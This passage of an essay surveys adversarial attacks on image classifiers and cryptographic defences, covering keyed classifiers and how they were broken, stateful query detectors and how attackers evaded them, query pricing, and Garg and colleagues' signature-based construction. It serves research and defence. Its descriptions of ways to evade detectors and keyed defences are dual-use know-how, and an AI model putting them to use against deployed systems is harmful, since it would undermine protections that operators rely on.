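2. If some value of the next part would raise that chance by at least a threshold $\tau$, the attacker puts in that value.
3. If the part's existing value would lower the chance by more than $\tau$, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't.
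4. Otherwise the attacker leaves the part alone and moves on.

Each change raises the chance by about $\tau$ or more, and the chance can't exceed 1, so about $1/\tau$ changes are enough. The parts the attacker leaves alone push the chance up and down by small amounts that mostly cancel. If $\tau$ is around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an input of $n$ parts, the attack changes on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ parts and nearly always produces a mistake.

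This attacker gets only yes-or-no answers, but can estimate how promising a partial guess is by averaging the answers over random completions of it. This works on a classifier because its mistakes make up a noticeable share of all inputs. If an attacker on a cipher fixes a few bits of the key and fills in the rest at random, practically every completion is wrong, so the average stays at zero whichever bits they fixed.

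If the classifier starts with an error rate of $\mu$ and the attacker wants to raise it to $\rho$, the average number of changes is at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

For $n = 150{,}528$, raising the error rate from 10% to 99% takes at most about 17,900 changes, or 12% of the input. For a starting rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit larger than the number of parts in the input, so it guarantees nothing. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) covers this case with an attack that scores each change by how much it multiplies the chance of a mistake. From 1%, this attack needs about 1,180 changes on average, or 0.8% of the input.

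"Polynomial time" describes how running time grows with input size, and here it grows steeply. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound rises as $n^{12}$, which for $n = 150{,}528$ is over $10^{62}$ steps, more than it takes to find an AES-128 key by guessing. Nobody would attack a real model this way. But doubling $n$ multiplies $n^{12}$ by only 4,096, whereas it would square an exponential running time. So in this setting, a defender can't make attack time grow exponentially by enlarging the input, as a cipher's designer can by lengthening the key.

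Etesami and colleagues also proved that blind search takes exponentially many queries, using a linear rule with random weights much like the one above. This holds for an attacker who picks all their queries in advance and, more surprisingly, for one who tests only inputs within the permitted distance. The second attacker gets the answer "no" to every query before the last, and so learns nothing that could guide the next one. An efficient attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers therefore has to query inputs far from the original. Scores and gradients remove that need because they are informative close to the original too.

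### Why photographs may be different

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs don't follow a product distribution, in which every pixel would be independent. A picture with independent pixels looks like television static. Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to data whose parts depend on each other, but in that version every change affects how the later parts are drawn, so a few early changes could lead to a completely different picture.

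The measure of distance also matters. Changing a few pixels completely is a different task from changing every pixel slightly, and Garg and colleagues note that the product-distribution theorem left the second case open. For independent bell curves and straight-line distance, Etesami and colleagues have a weaker result. With a 1% error rate, 99% of inputs lie within about 4.7 units of a mistake, but their algorithm is only guaranteed to find one within a distance of around $n^{1/4}$ times logarithmic factors. For $n = 150{,}528$, $n^{1/4}$ is about 20 units. Their proof leaves open whether mistakes between those distances are hard to find.

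Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. A defence based on hardness therefore remains possible, but this isn't evidence that one exists. Gradient attacks on photographs work well in practice without a theorem guaranteeing that they will.

### Continuous problems can be hard

It would be easy to blame continuity for all this, since an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can't change a key bit slightly. However, some problems about continuous functions are as hard as those behind modern ciphers. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied the function

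$$f(x) = \cos(2\pi\gamma\langle w, x\rangle)$$

where $w$ is a secret direction of length 1, $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the sum of the numbers in $x$ weighted by $w$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the cosine oscillates. A learner receives random inputs, with coordinates that follow independent bell curves, and the value of $f$ at each, plus a little noise. The task is to predict $f$ slightly better than a constant guess would.

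Song and colleagues proved that if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt{d}$ and the noise isn't too small, any polynomial-time learner would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard in the worst case. The proof uses a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced this version and linked it to lattice problems through a quantum reduction. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a classical reduction, and *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) uses the continuous version as a hardness assumption.

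The function is smooth, but a nearly correct guess at $w$ can still predict almost nothing. For $d = 150{,}528$, the smallest $\gamma$ the theorem allows is about 776. A guess that is off by $1/\gamma$, less than a tenth of a degree, produces predictions whose correlation with the truth is about $e^{-2\pi^2}$, or three in a billion. The examples contain enough information to find $w$, and a learner with exponential time can do so by testing a fine grid of directions.

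However, this result is about learning from random examples, and an attacker often has more. Anyone who has $w$ can turn a value of $+1$ into $-1$ by moving the input a distance of $1/(2\gamma)$ along $w$. An attacker who can choose inputs can compare the outputs for inputs that differ slightly, much as with the linear classifier. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for learning a class of simple networks from such queries, including networks that closely approximate this cosine. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that deeper networks can resist even chosen queries, assuming that pseudorandom functions exist. These are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In effect, such a network contains a cipher whose key is in the network's weights.

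### Roughness without hardness

A classifier built on the cosine would be useless, because saving a picture to a file would scramble its label. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole level. For photographs whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, rescaled to fit the theorem, this rounding typically moves the cosine through three or four full cycles.

A function is hard to search when its values near a solution give no hint of where the solution is, and such functions tend to be jagged. A useful classifier should give the same label to a photograph and to a slightly darker or noisier copy, and that regularity helps an attacker predict the effect of a change. These two requirements are in tension, but a model might meet both by being stable around natural pictures and jagged elsewhere. Garg and colleagues regard it as an open question whether hardness can protect practical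 tasks such as image classification.

Several early defences hid a model's gradient without making its mistakes harder to find, which is called *gradient masking*. Goodfellow and Papernot describe a model that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can watch the cat figure rise as they alter the picture. If the model reports only "airplane", small changes have no visible effect, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still labels as "cat" every picture it wrongly labelled that way before. The attacker can train a smooth model of their own, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original, where they often work. Goodfellow and Papernot found that even adversarial training, as practised then, worked partly by masking gradients.

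The 2018 re-evaluation by Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, mentioned earlier, showed how common the problem was. It broke seven of nine recent defences. Those seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. When a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, the attackers used a smooth approximation of that step to compute one. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. The defences had stopped particular search methods, but other methods that needed modest computation still worked.

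The cosine provides a mathematical counterpart to this. Even without noise, gradient methods and a broad class of statistical methods fail to learn it. Song and colleagues nevertheless recover $w$ in polynomial time from $d + 1$ examples, using a lattice algorithm from 1982, so the failure of gradient descent does not show that the noiseless problem is hard.

Worst-case hardness can mislead in a similar way. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a network has any adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. They also ran seven standard attacks on small networks for which they could compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. The best of the seven results overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

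## Secret keys, randomness and query limits as defences

Attackers find a classifier's mistakes with little effort by using its gradients, scores and labels to guide their search. A cipher's user denies attackers that kind of help by keeping a key secret, and some researchers have tried the same with classifiers.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that, as *Sitatapatra* (2019) summarises it, a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the value of its key. Designs leak through employees, manuals and captured equipment, and they take years to replace, while a key can be replaced in moments.

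A defence with no secret does badly by this standard. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence that uses a fixed public rule to distort measurements of a chip's power use so that an attacker's model misclassifies them. When the attacker distorted their own training data the same way and retrained, one classifier's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5% at the defence's strongest setting. The paper concludes that such a rule is obfuscation and not a robust defence.

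### A classifier with a key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a very simple keyed classifier:

1. The defender draws a random key, which fixes one shuffled order for the pixels of a picture.
2. The defender puts every training picture into that order and trains an ordinary network on the results.
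3. When someone submits a picture, the system shuffles it the same way, passes it to the network and returns the label.

The attacker may know the design and the training data and may see the labels, but not the key, the shuffled pictures or anything else inside the system. Taran and colleagues tested the keyed network on pictures that fool an ordinary network of the same architecture. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ordinary network misclassified 92% to 100% of these pictures and the keyed network 9% to 18%. On unaltered digits, the key raised the error rate from 1% to at most 3%. The 784 pixels of a digit can be arranged in about $2^{6{,}413}$ orders, too many for an attacker to guess the right one.

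Shuffling a whole picture destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels, which matters more for photographs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found that such shuffling cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 65%, and accuracy on ImageNet to 10%. They instead divided each picture into small blocks and changed every block in the same way, set by a secret key. One variant shuffles the pixel values within a block, another inverts half of them (so dark becomes light), and a third encrypts half of them.

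With blocks of four by four pixels, the three variants kept 92% to 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 72% on ImageNet, where an undefended network had 74%. AprilPyone and Kiya ran a standard gradient attack using a guessed key. It succeeded on every picture against the undefended networks, but on only 2% to 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 4% to 7% of ImageNet pictures against the keyed networks. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, the encrypting variant kept 91% accuracy, compared with 46% for a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training.

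### Getting past the key without finding it

A key of $k$ bits forces an attacker to do about $2^k$ work only if a wrong key is useless and there is no way around the key. AprilPyone and Kiya's own results for the inverting variant show both conditions failing. Larger blocks allow far more keys, yet they made the attack with a guessed key much more successful:

| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success with a guessed key |
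|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 | $2^{45}$ | 93.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 | $2^{188}$ | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | $2^{763}$ | 92.7% | 99.0% |

The four-by-four version resisted that attack, but a partly correct key still improved the network's accuracy. An attacker with the network's weights can therefore start from a random key, measure accuracy on 128 pictures, swap two entries of the key, and keep the swap if accuracy improves. Ten rounds take at most 11,280 trial swaps, whereas there are about $3 \times 10^{13}$ possible keys. Adversarial examples made with the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time. Against the shuffling and encrypting variants, examples made using the same search succeeded less than 4% of the time, so AprilPyone and Kiya considered those two resistant.

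The shuffling variant lasted two years before Rusu, Calian and colleagues broke it in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). They gave the attacker the weights and training data, as AprilPyone and Kiya had, and did not try to find the key. Their attacker trained a new front end that converted ordinary pictures into inputs that the frozen network would label correctly, then computed gradients through the front end and the network together. Accuracy fell from 97% on ordinary pictures to zero under attack.

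This attack needs the weights, which Taran and colleagues had assumed the attacker would not have. Keeping the weights secret as well as the key prevents it, but attackers can still train a substitute network. Networks trained on the same data tend to rely on the same patterns and make mistakes on the same inputs. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) measured this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine attacks on 181 models. Adversarial examples prepared on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks raised the average error of other ordinary networks from 6% to 77%, without any queries to the networks under attack.

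Keys reduce this overlap less than the early tests suggested. In AprilPyone and Kiya's test on CIFAR-10, attacks prepared on a substitute with a different key succeeded at most 6% of the time. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) used a stronger set of attacks on an ImageNet version of the block-wise defence. The defence kept 67% accuracy against pictures prepared on an ordinary network, but only 10% against pictures prepared on a substitute trained with a guessed key. Two of these researchers designed the original defence, and they now accept that carefully designed attacks can bypass it.

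Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence and tried hard to break it. It fits a small network to each incoming picture, starting from random values set by a 64-bit key, and passes that network's internal activity to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 93% accuracy with the right key. With 100,000 wrong keys, accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% at best, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. None of the wrong keys worked well enough to be useful for an attack. Attacks using substitutes trained under ten other keys did little better, leaving the classifier with 76% accuracy.

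The more successful attacks did not use the key. Adversarial examples made on a single unkeyed, adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 39%, and the front-end method cut it to 35%. Combining attacks from 23 substitutes cut it to 37%, but took about a hundred times the computation of a standard evaluation. Without the keyed step, the same front-end attack reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero, so the key did make attacks harder. But lengthening the key from 64 to 65 bits would not have increased the work needed for any of these attacks.

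*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to detect altered pictures using a secret key. The method rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. It then checks whether the rounded picture and an ordinary network's representation of the unrounded picture have matching neighbours among known pictures. The paper reports strong detection, including against attackers who adapt to the defence. A CIFAR-10 picture uses 3,072 secret bits, but I doubt they provide much of the protection. At a typical setting the two candidate primes are less than one brightness level apart, so a wrong key produces nearly the same rounded picture as the right one.

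New keys are also expensive. Taran and colleagues wanted every classifier, such as the one in each self-driving car, to have its own key, which requires training each one separately. *Sitatapatra* considers it practical to give different keys to several dozen families of devices, but not to every unit that sells for a few dollars. Even a few dozen keys can stop a single easy attack from working on every device, which may be their best use.

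Keeping the choice of defence secret protects a model very little. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks on defended models work much better if the attacker also prepares them on a defended model. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy lost to the best attack from 4.6 to 17.2 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know whether a model is defended can assume that it is, and secrecy saved at most about one percentage point of accuracy against any of the nine attacks. If the attacker could also pick the best attack, secrecy saved nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

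### Adding randomness

MaungMaung and colleagues' newer defence picks one of five keys at random for each picture. It also keeps the keyed layers' weights secret, so the attacker can't use Rusu and colleagues' method directly. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is 72%, compared with 80% for the undefended network.

MaungMaung and colleagues attacked the defence by training keyed layers with their own keys and searching for input changes that worked on average across those layers. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one key, 10.9% with three and 14.8% with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising at five keys, the most tested, and the researchers call for further evaluation.

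Averaging works against random noise in general. Suppose a defence adds noise of size $\sigma$ to each score, and the attacker wants to detect a real difference of size $\delta$. The average of $N$ answers has noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the attacker needs roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

queries. Doubling the noise quadruples the attacker's bill. That would be a cost exponent of 2 if noise were the defender's only cost, but noise also degrades the answers that honest users get, and the defender soon reaches a level they won't accept.

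Some newer defences distort the scores in the same way every time, so that averaging does not remove the distortion. One called AAA makes the reported scores rise and fall in ways that lead an attacker in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an attack that alternates between raising and lowering the score. This attack cut the accuracy of an AAA-defended classifier from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes another fixed distortion, which held up better than AAA and a randomised defence against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. Surviving two attacks is weak evidence of security, because later attacks have broken many earlier defences.

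### What each answer gives away

If the model stays on the defender's servers and the attacker has no good substitute for it, the attacker has to learn from the model's answers. The number of queries then limits how much the attacker can learn. Scores reveal the most, as they did with the linear classifier.

A label alone carries much less information. With 1,000 classes, it can convey at most about 10 bits, and usually almost none, because most small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. But labels are more informative at the boundary between two classes. An attacker can find a point on the boundary by blending the original picture with one from another class and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label switches. Ten queries locate the switch to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. From there, the label after each small random change gives about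 one bit, because it shows which side of the boundary the changed picture is on.

Label-only attacks improved by making better use of those bits. The Boundary Attack of 2018 moved along the boundary at random, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes it as having "extremely low query efficiency". Its successors average many random changes to estimate which way the boundary faces. Some also restrict the changes to smooth patterns, and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that this saves a significant number of queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes others that reuse earlier answers or start from a substitute model's gradient.

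Using smooth patterns can reduce the number of random changes an attack needs, roughly as follows. For a picture of 150,528 numbers and a nearly flat boundary, averaging about 2,400 random changes gives a direction that has a correlation of 0.1 with the best one. If a sixteenth as many numbers are enough to describe the smooth patterns, and the best direction lies mostly within them, about 150 changes give the same correlation.

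Hiding a model's scores makes attacks harder, but not impractical. Evans reported in 2018 that hiding a malware detector's score did not stop his group's search for PDFs that could evade it, because a yes-or-no answer was enough.

### Detectors that remember queries

Attackers who rely on queries usually send many nearly identical pictures, which honest users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each user's queries and checking it for similar pictures. The paper also introduced *query blinding*, which evades this defence by disguising each query with a random transformation. Separate histories also fail if accounts are cheap, because an attacker can spread queries across many of them. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore stores compact fingerprints of all users' queries in one place and rejects any query that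 closely matches an earlier one.

Blacklight reduced the success rate of the attacks of its time to 0%, even when they used query blinding. It clears its memory of past queries about once a day, and its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke Blacklight and three other detectors. Because a rejection reveals that two queries were too similar, their attackers used early rejections to learn how far apart queries had to be, then chose later ones that were different enough to pass but still useful. The success rate of the best attacks rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with practical numbers of queries. The attackers did not need to know which detector they faced, or whether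 there was one, so keeping its settings secret was of little use.

The defender could require larger differences between queries, but that would also block more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off. A June 2026 paper, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but look alike.

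Some detectors use more than the similarity between pairs of queries. *MalProtect* (2023), which protects malware classifiers, kept the evasion rate to about 18% at most, while earlier detectors mostly allowed over 60%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries in pairs is inherently prone to both false alarms and evasion by adaptive attackers. But no detector of this kind can catch an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model, because the defender receives only one query.

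### Charging for queries

Limiting queries or charging for them is simpler than detecting attacks. If each query costs $p$ and an attack takes $Q$ queries, the attacker pays $pQ$. Raising the price raises every honest user's bill in the same proportion, as with proof of work against junk email.

An attacker who can choose which pictures to attack needs fewer queries than the average. In Evans's 2018 figures, the black-box attack that averaged 60,378 queries on CIFAR-10 averaged only 15,795 on the 20 easiest pictures. A few pictures took about 10,000 queries, while the attack had not succeeded on others after 256,000. The relative gap was larger with full access to the model, where attacks averaged 82 steps overall and 3.6 on the 20 easiest pictures.

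An attacker doesn't know in advance which pictures will take the fewest queries to attack, but can make a good guess. To get 20 adversarial examples, an attacker who chose pictures at random needed 3.9 times as many queries as one who knew this in advance. An attacker who followed the simple rule of always working on the most promising picture needed only 1.3 times as many. Defenders who judge their protection by the average number of queries per picture therefore overestimate it by a factor of about three against anyone who doesn't mind which pictures they get.

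To make each of those 20 cheapest pictures cost an attacker $10,000, a defender would have to charge about 63 cents a query. An honest user who sends 1,000 queries a month would then pay $630. Charging for queries can work only if the defender finds a way to charge attackers much more than everyone else.

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tried to do this for attackers who copy a model by training their own on its answers. They charge in computation:

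1. The service estimates how much its answers to a user have revealed about its training data. The measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of what outputs reveal about the records behind them.
2. It compares that total with what an honest user would normally have run up after the same number of queries.
3. It sets a puzzle whose solving time grows exponentially with the difference.
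4. The user solves the puzzle and gets the labels.

The results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on which pictures the copier had:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, relevant pictures | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Copier, pictures from another collection | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
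| Copier, pictures from another collection | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Copier, relevant pictures | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The puzzles made copying about 160 times slower for someone with irrelevant pictures, while honest users waited 23% longer. A copier with relevant pictures was slowed only as much as an honest user and got the best copy. Even the longest delay for copiers in the table is about 24 hours of computing, which will not deter anyone who values the model. A copier could also spread queries over many accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query, but they left that for later work.

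Copying a model also makes charges for queries less effective against other attacks. After paying once to make the copy, an attacker can compute its gradients without further charge and send the original model only the finished adversarial examples.

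## A classifier made safe by digital signatures

Attackers fooled the keyed classifiers in the previous section without learning their keys. In the 2019 paper discussed earlier, Garg and colleagues constructed a classification task that prevents efficient attackers from doing this. Any efficient attacker who could make the classifier err noticeably more often than it does without an attack could also forge a digital signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do efficiently. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still fool the classifier.

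A signature scheme gives the signer two keys. The signer keeps the *signing key* private and uses it to compute a short string, the signature, for a message. Anyone with the public *verification key* can check whether a signature matches a message. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker who lacks the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

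### A game for classifiers

Garg and colleagues define safety through a game, as cryptographers do for ciphers. The attacker may make only a limited number of changes to an input.

1. The challenger trains a classifier on random examples.
2. The challenger draws one more example, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query the classifier and draw further examples, then returns an input $x'$.

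The classifier can either label an input or reject it. An attacker who returns an altered input wins if it is within the permitted number of changes and the classifier gives it a wrong label. An attacker who returns $x$ unaltered wins if the classifier rejects it or gives it any label other than $y$, so a classifier can't qualify as safe by rejecting everything.

The attacker's chance of winning is the classifier's *risk*. A classifier is *computationally robust* with risk $R$ if every attacker whose computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size wins with probability at most $R$, plus a negligible amount. Its risk against attackers with unlimited computation may be much higher, because they win whenever a suitable $x'$ exists, however hard it is to find. Certified defences, mentioned in the first section, aim to stop even these attackers.

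Every step the challenger takes is efficient, so anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning too often.

### Signing every input

The construction starts with an ordinary classifier that does well on natural inputs but is easy to fool. Let $\alpha$ be its error rate on natural inputs and $\beta$ the much higher rate at which an attacker can fool it with at most $b$ changes. As an illustration, take $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 99\%$. Garg and colleagues first describe a simple way to build a new task around it:

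1. Someone draws a pair of keys, publishes the verification key and keeps the signing key.
2. They attach a signature to every input.
3. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the new classifier returns the old classifier's label. Otherwise it rejects the input.

An attacker gains nothing by changing only the signature, because the old classifier still receives the same picture. If the attacker changes the picture, they need a new signature to match, which they can't compute efficiently. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a picture that the old classifier gets wrong and then try every possible signature until one is valid.

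The signature must be short because replacing it uses up some of the attacker's permitted changes. A short signature lets an attacker with unlimited computing power win with few changes, though it does not help the defender. This creates the gap between the two kinds of attacker that Garg and colleagues wanted to prove.

They saw two faults in this version. First, the learner needs the published key as well as examples, when it is supposed to work from examples alone. If tasks could come with extra information, someone could supply a description of a robust classifier and there would be nothing left to learn. Second, only the holder of the signing key can produce examples, so nobody else can draw the samples that the game requires.

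### A fresh key for every input

Garg and colleagues remove both faults by giving each input its own pair of keys. Whoever produces an example generates a new pair, signs the picture, and attaches the signature and verification key. The classifier reads the key from the input, so the learner needs no published key and anyone can produce examples.

However, an attacker can also generate a key pair, sign an altered picture with it, and swap in the new verification key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an *error-correcting code*, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to recover the original key even after someone has changed up to a certain fraction of the bits. Suppose the encoded key is a million bits long and the code can correct errors in 10% of them. Swapping the key then takes more than 100,000 changes. An attacker limited to fewer can't replace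 the original key, and they don't have the signing key that matches it.

| What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The attacker wins only if the old classifier was already wrong, which has probability $\alpha$ |
| The signature | The classifier rejects the input or gives the same label as before |
| The picture | The signature no longer matches, so the classifier rejects the input |
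| The picture and the signature | The attacker has to forge a signature |
| The picture, the signature and the key | The attacker needs more changes than the rules permit |

The proof is a reduction that turns any attacker who wins noticeably more often than $\alpha$ into a forger of signatures. The forger samples a picture, obtains one signature on it, assembles the input and runs the attacker. If the attacker returns a different picture and the classifier accepts it, the accompanying signature is a forgery. Each key signs only one picture, so the scheme needs to resist only forgers who have seen a single signature. Such schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. To make the signatures short enough, Garg and colleagues assume that inverting some of these functions takes exponential time.

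Unlike the keyed classifiers, the finished classifier contains no secret, so an attacker who has all its code and weights still lacks the signing key.

### The size of the gap

Let $n$ be the length of the encoded key, $\rho$ the fraction of errors the code can correct, and $\ell$ the length of the signature. The main theorem has two parts:

- Efficient attackers who may make up to $\rho n$ changes win with probability at most $\alpha$, plus a negligible amount.
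- Unlimited attackers who may make $b + \ell$ changes win with probability at least $\beta$.

In the illustration, suppose $b$ is 2,000 bits and a signature takes 512 bits. Efficient attackers win about 5% of the time even with 100,000 changes, while attackers with unlimited computing power win 99% of the time with 2,512 changes.

If the hardness assumption holds, a designer can make forgery exponentially harder by lengthening the keys and signatures, with little extra work for honest users. The cost exponent therefore rises with key length, as it does for a cipher. The signed classifier has all five of the features that account for a cipher's advantage, but all five come from the signature scheme, and the original classifier inside is still as easy to fool as before.

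The theorem is compatible with Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's efficient attack, which counts the classifier's mistakes on random completions of an input. A signature depends on the whole picture, so almost every random completion would fail the signature check, and the attacker would learn nothing about where the mistakes are.

The result covers only one particular classifier, and somebody might train another for the same task that even attackers with unlimited computing power can't fool. Garg and colleagues rule this out for efficient learners by adding signatures to a task on which no efficient learner can produce such a classifier.

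### When the classifier has to answer

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, must give a label even when the input looks suspicious. For these, Garg and colleagues construct a different task, in which the label depends on whether a signature is valid. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and many copies of one string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy.

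To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker would have to spoil every copy of the signature, which takes too many changes, and to turn a 0 into a 1, they would have to forge a signature. The classifier makes no mistakes on natural inputs, and an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of causing one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can compute a valid signature and write it over one copy, which works on every input labelled 0. Half of all inputs have that label, so the risk under this attack is one half, the same as random guessing.

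However, this construction can't protect an existing task. It gives a robust classifier for recognising signatures, which doesn't help a car that has to recognise stop signs.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, describes a classifier that recovers the label instead of rejecting the input. The scheme stores a one-bit label and its signature together in a code that allows *list decoding*. After tampering, the decoder produces a short list of possible originals that always includes the right one. The classifier then picks the entry with a valid signature. There is only one, because an efficient attacker can't get another validly signed entry onto the list.

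On this task, a model also needs fewer parameters to resist efficient attackers than to resist unlimited ones. Each input contains a second, disguised copy of the label, which only a model that has learned a certain long string can read. Against efficient attackers, a model can ignore that copy and use a small fixed number of parameters, but against unlimited attackers it needs the string, and therefore about as many parameters as the string has bits. The designer can make the string as long as any fixed power of the security parameter.

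### Why the gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a classifier's risk is at most $\alpha$ against efficient attackers and at least $\beta$ against unlimited ones, where $\beta$ is noticeably larger than $\alpha$. Suppose also that anyone can efficiently draw examples and measure distances. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average.

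The proof turns the game into a puzzle generator:

1. Train the classifier and draw a fresh example.
2. Write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some permitted change would fool the classifier. Any solution to the formula describes such a change.
3. Bundle many of these formulas together and ask for solutions to a share of them halfway between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

With the figures used earlier, about 990 formulas in a bundle of 1,000 have solutions, but an efficient algorithm working on them one at a time would solve about 50. Solving the puzzle requires solutions to 520 of the formulas. That many solutions almost always exist, but further bundling makes any efficient algorithm's chance of finding them negligible.

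If a classifier has such a gap, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, which would mean that P differs from NP. So, as with ciphers, nobody can prove that a classifier has the gap without either settling whether P differs from NP or relying on a hardness assumption. Average-case hardness is not enough to give cryptographers a usable cipher, because the generator produces hard puzzles without their solutions, whereas a one-way function requires someone to start with the solution and compute the puzzle from it. In the paper's conclusion, Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a gap also implies one-way functions.

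### What the signature protects

The construction does not improve the old classifier itself. If altering a few pixels made it label a picture of a bus as an ostrich, the same alteration still does. The signature check only prevents an attacker from making that alteration undetected in someone else's signed picture.

In the first version, with one published key, a valid signature shows that the picture came from the holder of the signing key. Using a fresh key for each input removes this guarantee, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign any picture, including one that fools the classifier. Such a picture counts as a failed attack only because it differs from the challenger's example in too many places. An attacker who can submit any input, like the malware author in Evans's objection, can therefore fool the classifier immediately.

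Most real photographs are unsigned. A defender who rejects unsigned pictures turns away nearly all honest users, but one who accepts them lets an attacker remove the signature before altering the picture.

Garg and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their task is ad hoc. They answer that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier at all. They take their result to show that "we are living in the better world", meaning one where hardness sometimes helps. Existing certificates cover attackers with unlimited computing power, and they suggest that certifying the same classifiers only against efficient attackers might allow guarantees against larger changes.

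This reply is fair as a claim about what is possible, because a single example refutes the claim that limits on an attacker's computation can never matter. But we can infer little about photographs from it, because the example's hardness comes entirely from material that the designers attached. Garg and colleagues list as their first open question whether image classification can be computationally robust without such additions.

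### Dependence on the distance measure

Most theorems in this area assume a fixed measure of the size of a change, which *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) argues is often unrealistic. A change that people don't notice may alter a few pixels, or shift or rotate the whole picture slightly. No single measure rates all of these changes as small, and a defender may not know by which measure the attacker will keep changes small.

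They constructed a task to show how much this can matter. In its simplest form, an input consists of three encryptions of the same label under three very long keys. A distance measure protects two of the encryptions by making any change to them exceed the attacker's allowance, but the attacker can change the third freely. A learner who knows which two are protected can store the key to one of them and ignore the rest.

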